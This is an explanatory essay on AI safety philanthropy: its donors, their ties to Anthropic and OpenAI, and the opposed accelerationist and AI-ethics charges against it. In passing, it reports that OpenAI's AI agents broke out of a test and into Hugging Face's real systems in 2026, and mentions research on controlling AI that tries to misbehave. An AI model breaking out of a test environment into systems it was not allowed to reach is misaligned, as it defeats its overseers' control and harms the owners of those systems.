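# Two opposed charges against AI safety philanthropy: that it restrains the AI industry, and that it promotes it

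## Who pays for AI safety research, and what ties the donors to AI companies

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for research, policy work and advocacy on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include the use of AI to build biological weapons and the loss of human control over very capable systems. The worst are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A handful of very rich donors, most with fortunes from technology, provide much of the money. Some have owned shares in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, or have had friends or relatives who run those companies.

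Critics object to this giving for opposite reasons. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and under fewer laws, say safety philanthropy funds alarm about AI in order to restrain the industry through regulation. AI-ethics critics, who are scholars and campaigners mostly studying the harms of systems already in use, say it promotes and entrenches AI companies through donors tied to them. Both groups rely on the same record of grants, shareholdings, board seats and family ties, but they disagree about what the donors want.

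### The donors and what they pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in AI safety. Its staff look for promising grants and recommend them to donors, mainly Good Ventures. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, give away their money through Good Ventures, according to Newsio. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* puts the foundation's assets at $10.1 billion, based on its latest available tax filing. Coefficient Giving also funds global health research, housing reform and farm animal welfare.

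That mix of causes comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money and time. Effective altruists ask how many people a problem affects, how much an extra dollar would change, and whether anyone else already funds work on it. AI catastrophe ranked high on these criteria in the 2010s because it might affect everyone and almost nobody funded work on it.

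Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several evaluators each judge how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their judgements into one list of grants. The fund gave about $16 million in 2022 and about $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn also gives a good deal outside it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants and runs its own campaigns. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The largest gift to the institute came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so its money does not all come from people with AI shares. Sam Bankman-Fried was another big donor until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

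Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) lists grants to several kinds of organisation, with the largest sums going to policy work. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave RAND, another think tank, $5.5 million for work on AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity. It gave the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, $5.2 million in late 2022. It also paid the salaries of fellows in congressional offices through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

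Donors also spend heavily on technical research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even when they try to misbehave, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI called in Redwood afterward.

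METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. It declines money from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free. Anthropic also agreed that year to give METR access to its employees and internal transcripts for eight weeks. How much of METR's budget can be traced to Moskovitz is disputed. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, claimed that METR's money comes partly from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos repeated the claim but said it had not checked it.

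Journalism receives much less. Coefficient Giving lists two awards, totaling $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell says that these awards made up most of its funding as of 2025 and that no donor controls its reporting.

A grantee is usually connected to an AI company indirectly, through a donor. A researcher at Redwood, for example, depends on a donor who may have an interest in Anthropic. That interest could influence the researcher's findings only through the donor's choice of whom to fund and the researcher's beliefs about what will keep the money coming. Critics who add up grants, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt has done, measure the link between donor and grantee, but they need other evidence to establish the link between donor and company.

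### The ties, one by one

The oldest of these ties is with OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz founded. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo was a director of both Asana and OpenAI.

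Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million, and the other investors included Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to the EA Forum. About a year later, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting shares. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million and the rest for about $450 million, and used the proceeds to repay FTX's customers. Accounts of safety philanthropy that still treat those shares as a current financial tie between Bankman-Fried and Anthropic are out of date.

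Two people on the philanthropic side then took roles in Anthropic's governance. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of four directors in 2023 and left the board in May 2024. According to Levine, he held no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 and left that December. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's special shares carry no right to profits, and its present chair receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

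Karnofsky's family tie has lasted longer. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. By February 2025 he had taken a job at Anthropic, working on AI safety. He disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Holden Karnofsky*, his profile for an earlier post as a visiting scholar. He now has some exposure of his own. International Business Times' *Who Is Daniela Amodei?*, citing Fortune's reading of the prospectus, reported that her holding of about 241 million shares includes a small number of options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

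| When | Tie | Kind | State at the end of November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Altman leads a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana | Investment in a donor's company | No later account | Politico |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million over three years | Grant | Ended | Politico, Newsio |
| 2017–2021 | Karnofsky sits on OpenAI's board | Board seat | Ended | Fortune |
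| 2021 | Tallinn leads Anthropic's $124 million first round; Moskovitz takes part | Personal equity | Moskovitz's stake has gone to a nonprofit | EA Forum, Protos |
| 2022 | FTX buys $500 million of Anthropic shares | Equity of a donor's company | Sold in 2024 | Fortune |
| By October 2023 | Muehlhauser sits on Anthropic's board | Board seat | Ended in May 2024 | Politico |
| September 2023 | Matheny joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee seat | Ended in December 2023 | Politico |
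| By October 2023 | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei are married | Personal relationship | Continues | Politico, Carnegie Endowment |
| Early 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna move Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Equity held for charity | Continues | Protos |
| By February 2025 | Karnofsky works at Anthropic | Employment, with some equity | Continues | Fortune, International Business Times |

Several of these ties ended years ago, so claims that treat them as current are out of date. When Politico published its article in October 2023, an Open Philanthropy officer was on Anthropic's board, the head of a large grantee was one of the company's trustees, and Moskovitz held his Anthropic shares himself. None of this is true today, though the shares are now worth more.

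### Where Moskovitz's shares are now

In 2023 Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". According to Protos, Forbes later reported that he and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it was at most 0.8% of the company. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* dates the transfer to November 2025, probably through confusion with the date of the estimate.

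The two Forbes figures can be reconciled if Forbes priced the shares at the time of the transfer. A funding round in March 2025 valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and 0.8% of that is $492 million. By the autumn of 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, which would make 0.8% worth nearly $1.5 billion. If that guess about the pricing is right, the holding is close to the upper bound. At the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, 0.8% would be worth between $9 billion and $12 billion, depending on whether one counts only existing shares or also options and the like. New shares issued since Forbes made its estimate would reduce that somewhat.

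Moskovitz has said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, added that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. Good Ventures' tax filing lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private holdings together, and it does not name Anthropic. An outsider therefore cannot confirm from the filing which body holds the shares, or that none are still personally owned. Forbes's reporting agrees with Moskovitz's statement, though, and nobody has produced evidence against either.

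### Future giving and the stock market

A founder's shares in a private company are hard to sell, so they are hard to donate usefully. Tallinn has named this as one of the main limits on his own giving. A stock market listing removes that limit. In September 2026 Berger projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan reported that the projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

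Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company's market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). OpenAI had not listed by then. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, called Anthropic the first dedicated frontier laboratory to go public.

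Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. Ten months later, each held about $20 billion at the IPO's offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. The pledge was still 80%, so its value had risen about fivefold, to $112 billion in all. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and it has promised to match its staff's gifts of shares.

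There are good reasons to expect the donations to be smaller than these sums and to come later. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders, and anyone else with more than 0.5% of the company, face restrictions on selling for up to 365 days, which would apply to Moskovitz if his stake is near the 0.8% bound. At least one founder nevertheless plans to donate within weeks. The Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, published by Dagens PS, pointed out that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. The share price also dropped below $83 within a week of the listing.

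Berger's $40 billion covers philanthropy of every kind, not mainly AI safety, and charities for global health and animal welfare are already preparing to ask for some of it. Nobody has published a figure for AI safety's share, but even a small fraction would be large for the field. Two percent of the founders' $112 billion is more than $2 billion, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out $41 million in 2024.

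Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the valuations of frontier AI companies. This seems right for the expected new money, but it is less true of the field's current funding, because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and Good Ventures holds hundreds of other stocks. If Anthropic's founders and staff become the main source of money for safety research, groups like METR, which decline payment from AI companies, will have to decide whether a gift from a company's founder counts as payment from the company.

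### What each kind of tie could motivate

Critics and defenders often lump grants, shareholdings and marriages together as "financial ties", though these give people quite different reasons to act. A good part of their disagreement comes from this.

Open Philanthropy received no shares for its $30 million grant to OpenAI, so it gains nothing when OpenAI's value rises. The grant therefore cannot have given Open Philanthropy or its grantees a profit motive for anything they said afterwards. It did give Open Philanthropy access to OpenAI through Karnofsky's years on the board. It could also make Open Philanthropy reluctant to conclude that its money had helped build a dangerous company, which would be a motive to soften its public criticism of OpenAI. Any influence the money gave Open Philanthropy over OpenAI must have ended long ago, since Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion by 2023.

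Donors who own shares in an AI company have a profit motive. An owner of Anthropic shares gains when the company sells more, and when rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic. If the AI-ethics charge is about money, it depends on an interest of this kind and becomes a charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by or for the firms they should restrain. Share ownership is hard to reconcile with the accelerationist charge, because a shareholder who pays for strict limits on the whole industry is paying to make his own shares worth less.

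The strength of the motive depends on how much is at stake. Moskovitz had a net worth of nearly $19 billion in 2023. Anthropic's entire first funding round raised $124 million, so he paid less than 1% of that fortune for his shares. It is hard to believe that he started building up a field of research in 2015 to protect a purchase of that size in 2021. Anthropic's founders have nearly all their wealth in the company. Even after giving away 80%, each would keep about $4 billion that rises and falls with the share price.

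Tallinn has publicly defended his shareholding, describing his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders would have raised the money elsewhere, and that shares in AI companies pay off in the futures where AI advances fast and safety work needs the most money. He also grants that the criticism is fair. Wei Dai, a computer scientist from the same intellectual circle, turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. His refusal is some evidence that people close to these donors take the risk of bias seriously, and the bias he described can occur without any intention to profit.

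Moskovitz says his Anthropic equity is now held for charity, which would remove the motive of personal enrichment but leave an institutional one. A foundation with Anthropic shares can make more grants when the price rises, and its staff and grantees can expect bigger budgets. At the upper bound, the shares would be worth about as much as all the assets Good Ventures reported, so this incentive is too large to dismiss. Moskovitz's answer of "no personal benefit" therefore addresses the accusation of greed but not whether his foundation would lose money by damaging Anthropic. The foundation could reduce that potential loss by selling the shares once the restrictions allow and reinvesting elsewhere, and outsiders will learn more from whether it does so than from another statement.

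A personal relationship can influence a funder's judgement through trust and loyalty. Karnofsky helped to lead the largest funder in the field while his wife was president of Anthropic, whose conduct the funder's grantees study. Even with no money involved, he could easily have thought better of the company than a stranger would, or heard its side of a dispute first. A board seat without shares has a similar effect, since a director owes a duty to the company and comes to know its people. The usual remedies, recusal and disclosure, help with single decisions but do less about a general tendency to think well of someone. Karnofsky's marriage cannot explain the views of a RAND analyst or a Redwood engineer who has never met the Amodeis, unless his judgement shaped the choice of whom to fund, and he no longer works for the funder. The marriage also brings a financial interest, through a holding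 worth $19.8 billion at the offer price, so nobody can separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of money in his case.

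## The accelerationist charge: donors buy alarm to restrain the industry

Accelerationists pay less attention to who owns shares in Anthropic than to what the grants buy. In their own terms, the argument goes like this:

1. A few rich donors, most of them effective altruists, fund most of the work on existential risk from AI.
2. Their grantees produce warnings of catastrophe.
3. Journalists and campaigners, often on the same donors' money, spread the warnings.
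4. Lawmakers respond with limits on AI.
5. The United States loses economic growth and its lead over China.

People who hold this view consider the matter urgent because they fear losing to China. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, predicted that rules inspired by effective altruism would raise the price of cloud services for small businesses and leave consumers with fewer AI products, while state-backed Chinese firms surged ahead. Vice President JD Vance made the same point in a line quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

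The argument can hold even if everyone involved is honest. A donor may sincerely fear human extinction and fund people who share the fear, and the public could still hear more about extinction than it would if the funders were more varied. This mild version is much more plausible than the version in which billionaires plot to cripple an industry.

### What Weiss-Blatt counts

Much of the evidence comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has spent years tracing grants to groups concerned with existential risk. In 2023 she put the total at half a billion dollars, and a later summary gave $883 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that both sums left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. By her account, counting that organisation more than doubles the first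 figure, to about $1.1 billion, and raises the second to about $1.5 billion, without any new giving.

Her total of 17 October 2026, published as *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money*, is $2.879 billion. It includes transfers and projected commitments, both of which can push it above the amount actually spent. For example, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology. Adding that grant to the gifts that paid for it counts the same $500,000 twice. A projected commitment may arrive over several years, or not at all. The $2.879 billion is therefore a rough measure of money raised, moved and promised, not of spending on a publicity campaign.

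The money also pays for very different kinds of work. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to blogs. An engineer who tests ways to control a model that doesn't follow instructions isn't spreading alarm in any ordinary sense, although a campaigner may later quote her results.

A map of grants leaves out alarm that the big donors don't fund, including some of the most extreme rhetoric in the debate. Weiss-Blatt herself has written about Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group with slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All". She describes it as a loose grassroots group without the billionaire funding that supports much of the field. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alert about one of the group's founders, whom the group had just expelled.

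The map also leaves out money on the other side. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The Financial Times put the figure at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. Weiss-Blatt's total, which covers many years, is 0.4% of that, or about a day and a half of the four companies' spending. This comparison is a bit unfair to her, since data centres don't persuade voters and persuasion is cheap. It would be better to compare her total with the industry's spending on lobbying and advertising. But capital spending is some evidence of whether anyone has restrained the industry so far. West said the four companies spent 71% more on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

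Weiss-Blatt's claim that a small group of donors supplies much of the money is well supported. It is harder to establish what the grantees did with it.

### Funded journalists and paid videos

Her clearest example of funding for messaging is the grant to the Center for Humane Technology. Its stated purpose was policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". The center's co-founder Tristan Harris later featured prominently in *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI that opened in March 2026. Weiss-Blatt complains that the film presented him as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. She has a point, because a funder that pays for "messaging cohesion" wants separate groups to say similar things, so defenders of the field can't claim that nobody in it coordinates.

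The broader charge about journalism concerns the Tarbell Center, which pays for individual articles and places fellows in newsrooms. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, takes its title from the average grant per article, though some grants reach $20,000. Fellows work for up to two years at outlets that include NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. According to the article, Tarbell says in its defence that donors have no involvement, a panel of judges scores the applications, and its staff never see a story before publication.

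The Dossier answers that choosing which pitches to fund is already a form of editorial power, and that Tarbell's staff make the choice when the judges disagree. This is a good answer, because a funder can tilt coverage by paying for one kind of story and not another, and keeping donors away from the copy doesn't prevent that. A critic could measure how far the coverage tilts by comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, or with the fellows' own earlier work. The Dossier doesn't try, and it discusses no funded article. It also calls Moskovitz a "major shareholder" in Anthropic, which is a stretch for a stake of at most 0.8%.

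The sums are small for something said to explain "why so much of the corporate press covers AI like a horror film". The $3.7 million that Coefficient Giving lists for Tarbell would buy fewer than 500 articles at $7,600 each, and Tarbell also has fellows to pay. The funding isn't secret either. Tarbell publishes Transformer, a news site about AI, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses mid-article that Coefficient Giving is the site's main funder. This lets readers allow for any bias in the coverage but doesn't remove it.

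Paid video may reach more people than paid journalism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, turned to YouTube creators. The group's own videos had drawn about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The newspaper called this a change of strategy after a decade in which wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, still saw a "massive awareness gap with the public". *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026 safety money was also going into elections.

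### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires who had spent $1 billion on what he called propaganda. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He has also made a separate accusation of regulatory capture against the same network.

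In Roytburg's article, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth but also brings unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The organisation described what it funds as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The reply fairly answers the claim that Open Philanthropy opposes technology as such. It doesn't address the claim that its money changed public opinion, and a large funder of policy work presumably hopes to influence some people's views.

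Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known blog on effective altruism, gave Roytburg more direct replies. He said most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the subjects that concern the billionaires. He found the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right about this, and a warning's funding can't make it false either. But the funding does matter to a reader who can't check the warning and has to decide how far to trust the person giving it.

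The attack became something close to official policy in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Later that month a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. It described the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, and at odds with the administration's economic and nationalist agenda, according to an Axios report cited by Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. The memo also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its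 own story*). Some effective altruists do count the suffering of farmed shrimp when they compare charities.

Accusations like these are about the movement's values and have little bearing on whether its money has misled anyone about AI. An Economist editorial, which Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, remarked that critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". The editorial called the movement's moral arithmetic dangerous, but said that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress correctly and that many recent safety incidents resembled scenarios from their old blogs. If so, the donors paid for some accurate forecasts, and people who took those forecasts seriously weren't misled.

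Several effective altruists answered that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. This seems true, but it's a weak reply to a charge about money, because a field without a leader can still depend on one or two funders, and its members will know what those funders like.

### The Stanford Review's account of a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper at Stanford University, has published the most detailed version of the charge as a plot. Its writers allege a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown imposed by government. They reconstruct the summer of 2026 roughly as follows:

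- On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into real systems. Two days later the congressmen Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills.
- On 28 July some 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.
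- On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the break-in.
- In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted it.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

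The writers present these events as one campaign by tracing ties between the people involved. These ties include accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, conference talks, past jobs, political donations, shared housing and even former romantic partners.

This method would have produced much the same result if nobody had coordinated anything. So few donors have paid for work on AI catastrophe that almost anyone with ten years in the field will have worked for an organization they funded, or lived with somebody who did. Showing coordination requires evidence that would probably be missing if these people had acted separately, such as shared drafts, messages, or a grant for the purpose. It also requires a comparison with safety researchers who had no part in the events of that summer, since the same search would very likely find as many ties among them. The method would also link the article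 to the White House, because Sacks edited the Stanford Review as a student, but that link does not show that the White House planned the article.

Several of the links are also weak. The article connects Page Hedley of Guidelight to Sam Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley held that post from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. Another link goes through the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to argue for technological progress. The article also says that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded the institute and gives through the fund, but the article offers no evidence that he leads either.

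Two facts in the article carry some weight. Encode AI helped with the July letter and receives money from both of those organisations, so donor-funded staff did assist the campaign. The timing of Coxon's resignation is also suggestive. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, his account was less than a week old and had no followers, and Encode AI's general counsel reposted him within 15 minutes. Coxon clearly prepared his announcement with a journalist, and it looks as if some sympathisers knew it was coming. People who resign in protest often do this, and it isn't evidence that a donor paid for the announcement or that the same people had planned the July letter or Amodei's essay.

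The alleged plot would also have to include people who didn't need the donors' money. AI companies paid the salaries of the 1,300 signatories, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, don't depend on grants. Nor did any philanthropist arrange the break-in by OpenAI's own agents that started the whole sequence. A simpler explanation is that many people, some of them supported by donors, already believed AI was dangerous and all reacted to the same alarming news.

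### Whether the money caused the distrust

Sacks's version of the charge is that Americans distrust AI because donors paid to frighten them. Researchers could test part of this by showing funded videos or articles to randomly chosen people and comparing their opinions some weeks later with those of people who saw something else. They might also compare cities where a Tarbell fellow joined the local newspaper with similar cities where none did. If the donors' message moved opinion, surveys should also show that fear of extinction has grown faster than worries the donors don't promote. Sacks, The Dossier and the Stanford Review report no such tests.

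Sacks's poll comes closest, but it compares only two countries. China and the United States differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's funding, including censorship and recent economic growth. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 includes the same two figures along with those for other countries. In Canada 40% of people thought AI products did more good than harm, and in the Netherlands 36%, though neither country has America's concentration of safety donors. People in both countries follow American news, however, so those donors may have influenced opinion there too. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, though Sacks would have expected it to fall as the grants accumulated.

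In a newsletter post listed at Reletter's *AI PANIC*, Weiss-Blatt also reports a study under the headline that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", and adds that years of talk about extinction had failed to resonate. If she is right, the warnings can't have caused the distrust Sacks describes, though he relies on her research to say they did. The timing also fits his account badly, because for most of the past decade the donors focused on institutions and hardly addressed the public.

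Opinion has moved since then, so Adelstein's remark about what people fear needs qualifying. A Politico poll that Forlini cited in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a survey by the pollster David Shor in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses. So jobs still worry more people, but fear of extinction is no longer confined to a few enthusiasts. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

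The speed of the change is hard to explain if donors bought public opinion gradually. According to Shor, the importance voters attached to AI grew as much in the week of Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers themselves put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Forlini also observed that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. Inferring causes from timing alone would mean attributing some of that hostility to the White House.

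Donors may still have affected how far the news travelled and how people interpreted it. When Coxon resigned, donor-funded organisations already had staff who could explain his fears to reporters and members of Congress. Some of the movement's admirers credit it with more influence than its critics do. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an effective altruism conference in October 2026, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", as Khaleej Times reported.

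The charge is more plausible as an account of lawmakers' alarm than of the public's, since the donors spent a decade trying to reach lawmakers and their advisers, partly through the fellows they paid for in congressional offices. Representative Greg Casar came to worry about extinction through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to thezvi. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. After Coxon's resignation, Soares arrived in Washington to meet one representative, and about six came to question him. He said that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When Lieu introduced his bill in July, he said in his press release that the danger was "no longer theoretical" and cited the break-in at Hugging Face as his evidence.

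## The AI-ethics charge: warnings of extinction promote and protect the industry

Lieu's bill is the kind of result accelerationists complain about. AI-ethics critics look at the same warnings, reaching the same lawmakers, and conclude that AI companies gain from them. They have three separate arguments for this, though one writer will often make all of them in a paragraph:

- Promotion: a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is enormously powerful, which impresses investors, customers and journalists.
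- Distraction: talk of future catastrophe takes attention, money and lawmakers' time away from harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination.
- Creed: people who believe in the coming of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, respond by founding and funding the companies that race to build it.

These arguments need different evidence, and they are less compatible than critics tend to assume. The argument from creed works only if the founders believe what they say, while the cruder version of the promotion argument works only if they don't. A sincere believer can still notice that fear is good for business, but a critic who makes both arguments about the same person should explain what that person believed, and when.

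### Creed: fear as a reason to build

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), published in Wired weeks after FTX collapsed, argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that studies the harms of AI. Her complaint is about the movement's effects and does not depend on effective altruists being dishonest.

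In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the belief system TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). In *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and 19th-century Russian Cosmism. Torres says the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the human mind in all areas, grew out of this movement. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* opens with the fair question behind the paper: how did AGI become a dominant goal of the field?

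Part of the critics' answer is well supported. In February 2015 Sam Altman opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then predicted that AI would probably end the world, though some great companies would come first, and later that year he co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic followed. Fear of superintelligence can lead people to build it, because they often reason that somebody will build it anyway and that it had better be somebody careful.

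It's much less clear that the race depended on these people. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested heavily in AI, and their leaders mostly dismiss the danger. Open Philanthropy's grant was tiny compared with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The critics' best argument is about timing. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the investment boom of 2023, so if believers in superintelligence founded OpenAI, and donors who shared the belief helped it through its early years, they probably brought the boom forward, though nobody can say by how much.

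In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan calls TESCREALism a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the term is informative. It poorly explains who builds AI. Yudkowsky comes from the Rationalist part of the bundle and wants AI development shut down, while Altman runs one of the companies Yudkowsky wants to stop. If people with much the same beliefs act in opposite ways, something else must explain the difference, perhaps ambition or confidence in their own carefulness. Even if the history linking the bundle to eugenics is right, it is not evidence about what a grant to an AI safety lab does today.

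Still, safety donors should find the creed version of the charge the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a hidden motive and much of the evidence for it comes from their own record.

### Promotion, and Vinsel's "criti-hype"

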